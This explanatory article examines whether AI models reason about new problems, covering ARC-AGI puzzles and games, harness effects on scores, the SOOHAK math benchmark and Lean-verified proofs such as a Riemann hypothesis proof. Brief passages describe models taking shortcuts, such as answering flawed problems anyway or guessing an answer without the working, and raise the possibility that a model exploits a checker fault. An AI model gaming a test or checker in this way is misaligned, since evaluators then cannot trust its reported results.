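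The first two versions use coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the small invented puzzle below, letters stand for colours, dots stand for empty squares, and slashes separate rows.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · / · B · / · · · | · · · / · · · / R B · |
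| Example 2 | G · · / G · Y / · · · | · · · / G · · / G · Y |
| Test | Y · R / Y · · / · · · | ? |

Each coloured square falls to the bottom of its column, so the answer is · · · / Y · · / Y · R. Moving every square down one row fits the second example but not the first, and it gives the wrong answer on the test.

The best entry in the 2025 contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same test in July 2026, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The contest entries had to run on very little computing power, so the gap between the two ARC-AGI-2 scores overstates the progress between those dates.

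Despite models' high scores on the grids, ARC Prize was not convinced that they could reason about anything new. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), argues that models reason well only where their training has given them enough knowledge, and that this leads to new forms of contamination.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small video games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and used by ARC Prize for its own tests, and 55 are for a private competition.

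In the game cd82, for example, the player has a container of paint and sees a target picture at the top left of the screen. One action turns the container and another dips it. The player has to discover what each action does, realise that the picture is the goal, and turn the container the right way before dipping it.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns

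$$\min\left(1,\; (h/a)^2\right)$$

for that level, and later levels count for more. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore earns only 1%. ARC Prize also planned to stop models at five times the human count. A level finished exactly at that limit would earn 4%, so a total score below 1% would mean that a model had failed to finish most levels, and had not merely been slow.

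The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI later estimated from game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Unknown games taken for familiar ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two leading models of spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to work out how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

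The models also mistook unknown games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and then wasted actions on the wrong game's controls. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's guess that "the central object might be the ball".

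A third kind of failure comes closest to a shortcut. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The game requires matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. The second level was not, and Opus kept clicking on each target until the run ended. Opus had picked up the false rule during the game, whereas the shortcuts in earlier sections came from training.

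Comparing a new game with an old one, as people also do, is a fault only when the player keeps the comparison after the evidence contradicts it. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

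GPT-5.5's shifting interpretations may have had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test discarded OpenAI models' private reasoning after every action. A model that has to interpret the game afresh on each turn will probably keep changing its interpretation. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because ARC Prize had to run it in a special mode to get descriptions of its reasoning. Neither point explains why Opus kept its wrong theories.

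### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores rose quickly over the next few months. All the scores in this table come from ARC Prize's standard test.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | between March and July | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | between March and July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | between March and July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
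| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% |

The first figure reflects rescoring. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A change in the human baseline may explain the difference. The Decoder described the baseline at launch as the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize now describes it as the median of the players who finished a level. The median is easier to match.

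When the record was 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. In September, Astra either mastered it or came close, depending on which of its two scores one uses.

### What the two harnesses measure

A harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. With this harness, Astra's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and compaction shortens long conversations without simply dropping the oldest part.

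| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise.

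OpenAI had already shown in July how much memory affects scores. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its earlier moves as well as the reasoning behind them.

Much of Astra's apparent failure to learn the rules therefore came from forgetting them. Astra has the same weights under both harnesses, so a difference in training can't explain the 37-point gap between its best scores. Memory might also explain why Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With no hidden reasoning to lose, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes it kept. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result.

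A harness can also contain the solution. In a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The strategy that failed to generalise came from the harness's designers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

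### General ability or practice

ARC Prize attributes the gains to better reasoning. It says that stronger logic let Opus 5 explore and plan more independently, and that Astra turns each game into a compact set of rules and writes plans in its own shorthand. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists changes to two of the game's mechanisms in order. Such notes are better evidence of how the model solves a game than an ordinary chain of thought, because under the Standard harness the model relies on them to remember what it has worked out.

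With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

However, efficiency could also come from practice. Someone who has played hundreds of similar games needs fewer experiments to understand a new one. The human testers were members of the public seeing each game for the first time. Developers have known the format since March at the latest, so training on similar games could have made even the semi-private ones familiar to the models, as with the held-out half of MuSR.

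The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for this explanation. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

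As Ning says, one would expect this pattern from training on a particular kind of game, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. It is also one person's benchmark, and the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar combinations seems to depend on very few games. A similar test of Astra would be more informative, since its ARC-AGI-3 score was twice as high.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games are small, always respond in the same way to the same action, and have fixed goals. It had also warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In the spring, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

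### Research problems, and problems with no answer

For SOOHAK, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Seoul National University, EleutherAI and elsewhere, 64 mathematicians wrote 439 problems from scratch and confirmed that they had not used AI. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that on 340 problems at graduate and research level, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%, the best GPT-5 model 26% and Claude Opus 4.5 10%. Of these problems, 124 were not solved by any model.

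Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date. They are also weak evidence about shortcuts, because the problems are hard for everyone. On a selection of 79 problems, 25 people in five groups solved 51% between them, and Gemini solved 61%. People with mathematics olympiad experience did better than researchers with PhDs, probably because everyone had only four and a half hours.

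The other 99 problems each have a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing assumption, and a model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. A very simple example would be a problem in which 30 seats are empty in a hall with only 4 rows of 6. The open model GLM-5 did best, at just under 50%, and the Qwen3 models scored below 3%.

Answering a flawed problem anyway may well be a shortcut. RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check, so nearly every training problem has an answer, and a model loses nothing by always giving one. SOOHAK also states that current training does not directly address flaw detection. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores on the sound problems but did not similarly improve flaw detection, which is hard to explain if the models lacked only mathematical skill.

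However, the benchmark does not pair each flawed problem with a sound version, so nobody can tell whether a model missed a flaw because it never looked for one or because it did not understand the mathematics well enough to see it.

### Open problems and proofs that a computer can check

An open research problem is new in a stronger sense, because nobody has published a solution. Models solved several in 2026, but the evidence that the solutions are correct varies. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced a PhD-level result in number theory in under two hours. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks.

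In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster published three results with Lean-checked proofs and held back another whose check had not finished.

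On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions.

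International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the result but noted that no human fully understood it yet.

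These proofs are the strongest evidence against the shortcut explanation. A shortcut works when a test accepts an answer without the working. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so guessing that answer would have been easy but would have proved nothing. Lean requires every step of a proof, so Claude could not skip the working as Alam and Rastogi's model did when it guessed a sequence's length without finding the sequence. Claude also could not have memorised the proof, because none was known.

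A model might still exploit a fault in the checker or prove something easier than the real conjecture. To guard against this, the reviewers used separate tools to confirm that the theorem matched the definition already in Lean's library, and they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean's checker, unlike an AI model, works by fixed logical rules, so one model isn't approving another's work.

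The argument is much stronger for the proof than for the way Claude found it. A model with access to a checker can try many steps and discard those that fail, so it could choose steps using unreliable cues and still finish with a valid proof. People also contributed to the work, which Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute for a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and that Claude worked out how many times to apply it. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

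Famous successes also don't show how often models succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao checked systematically across open problems posed by Paul Erdős and found a success rate of only 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. He did this before the strongest current models came out, so the rate may be higher now. Even a low rate contradicts the claim that models can only repeat known solutions, but it doesn't show how reliably they reason about new problems.

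### What each side has had to accommodate

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, but he accepts that recent results are impressive. After models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he and Ernest Davis wrote that even very successful mathematicians might list such a feat on their CVs all their lives, Quanta Magazine reports. The medals came soon after *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that models' performance collapsed completely as puzzles grew larger.

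Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose group ran the maze experiments with swapped traces, objects to treating a model's written steps as a record of its thinking. He has also argued that language models are good at proposing solutions but need an outside checker to guarantee them. The Riemann proof fits this second view quite well, because confidence in it comes from checking it in Lean. The proof is harder to reconcile with any suggestion that models only rearrange familiar material.

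Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether a model reaches the right answer through the concept the puzzle is meant to test or through surface cues, as in the institute's study of visual puzzles. A rise in accuracy doesn't answer this question, but Astra's score is harder to explain by surface cues, because each new level changes how the rules combine and a false rule tends to fail, as it did for Opus 4.7 in ka59.

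Those who see general reasoning in these models point to Astra's notes, its efficiency and the proofs. They have also had to account for the flawed problems in SOOHAK, Opus 5's lower score on an unfamiliar combination of rules, and the scores when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Models were already doing well on the earlier versions, but all of them scored below 1% on the new one. The harness partly explains the low scores, but a threefold improvement like GPT-5.6 Sol's would still have left every model below 2%.

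The next new format will therefore be a useful test of the two views. If models have learned to work out unfamiliar rules in general, they should score high on it before developers can train them on anything similar. If the gains came mostly from practice on games of this kind, scores should start low again and rise once the format is public.
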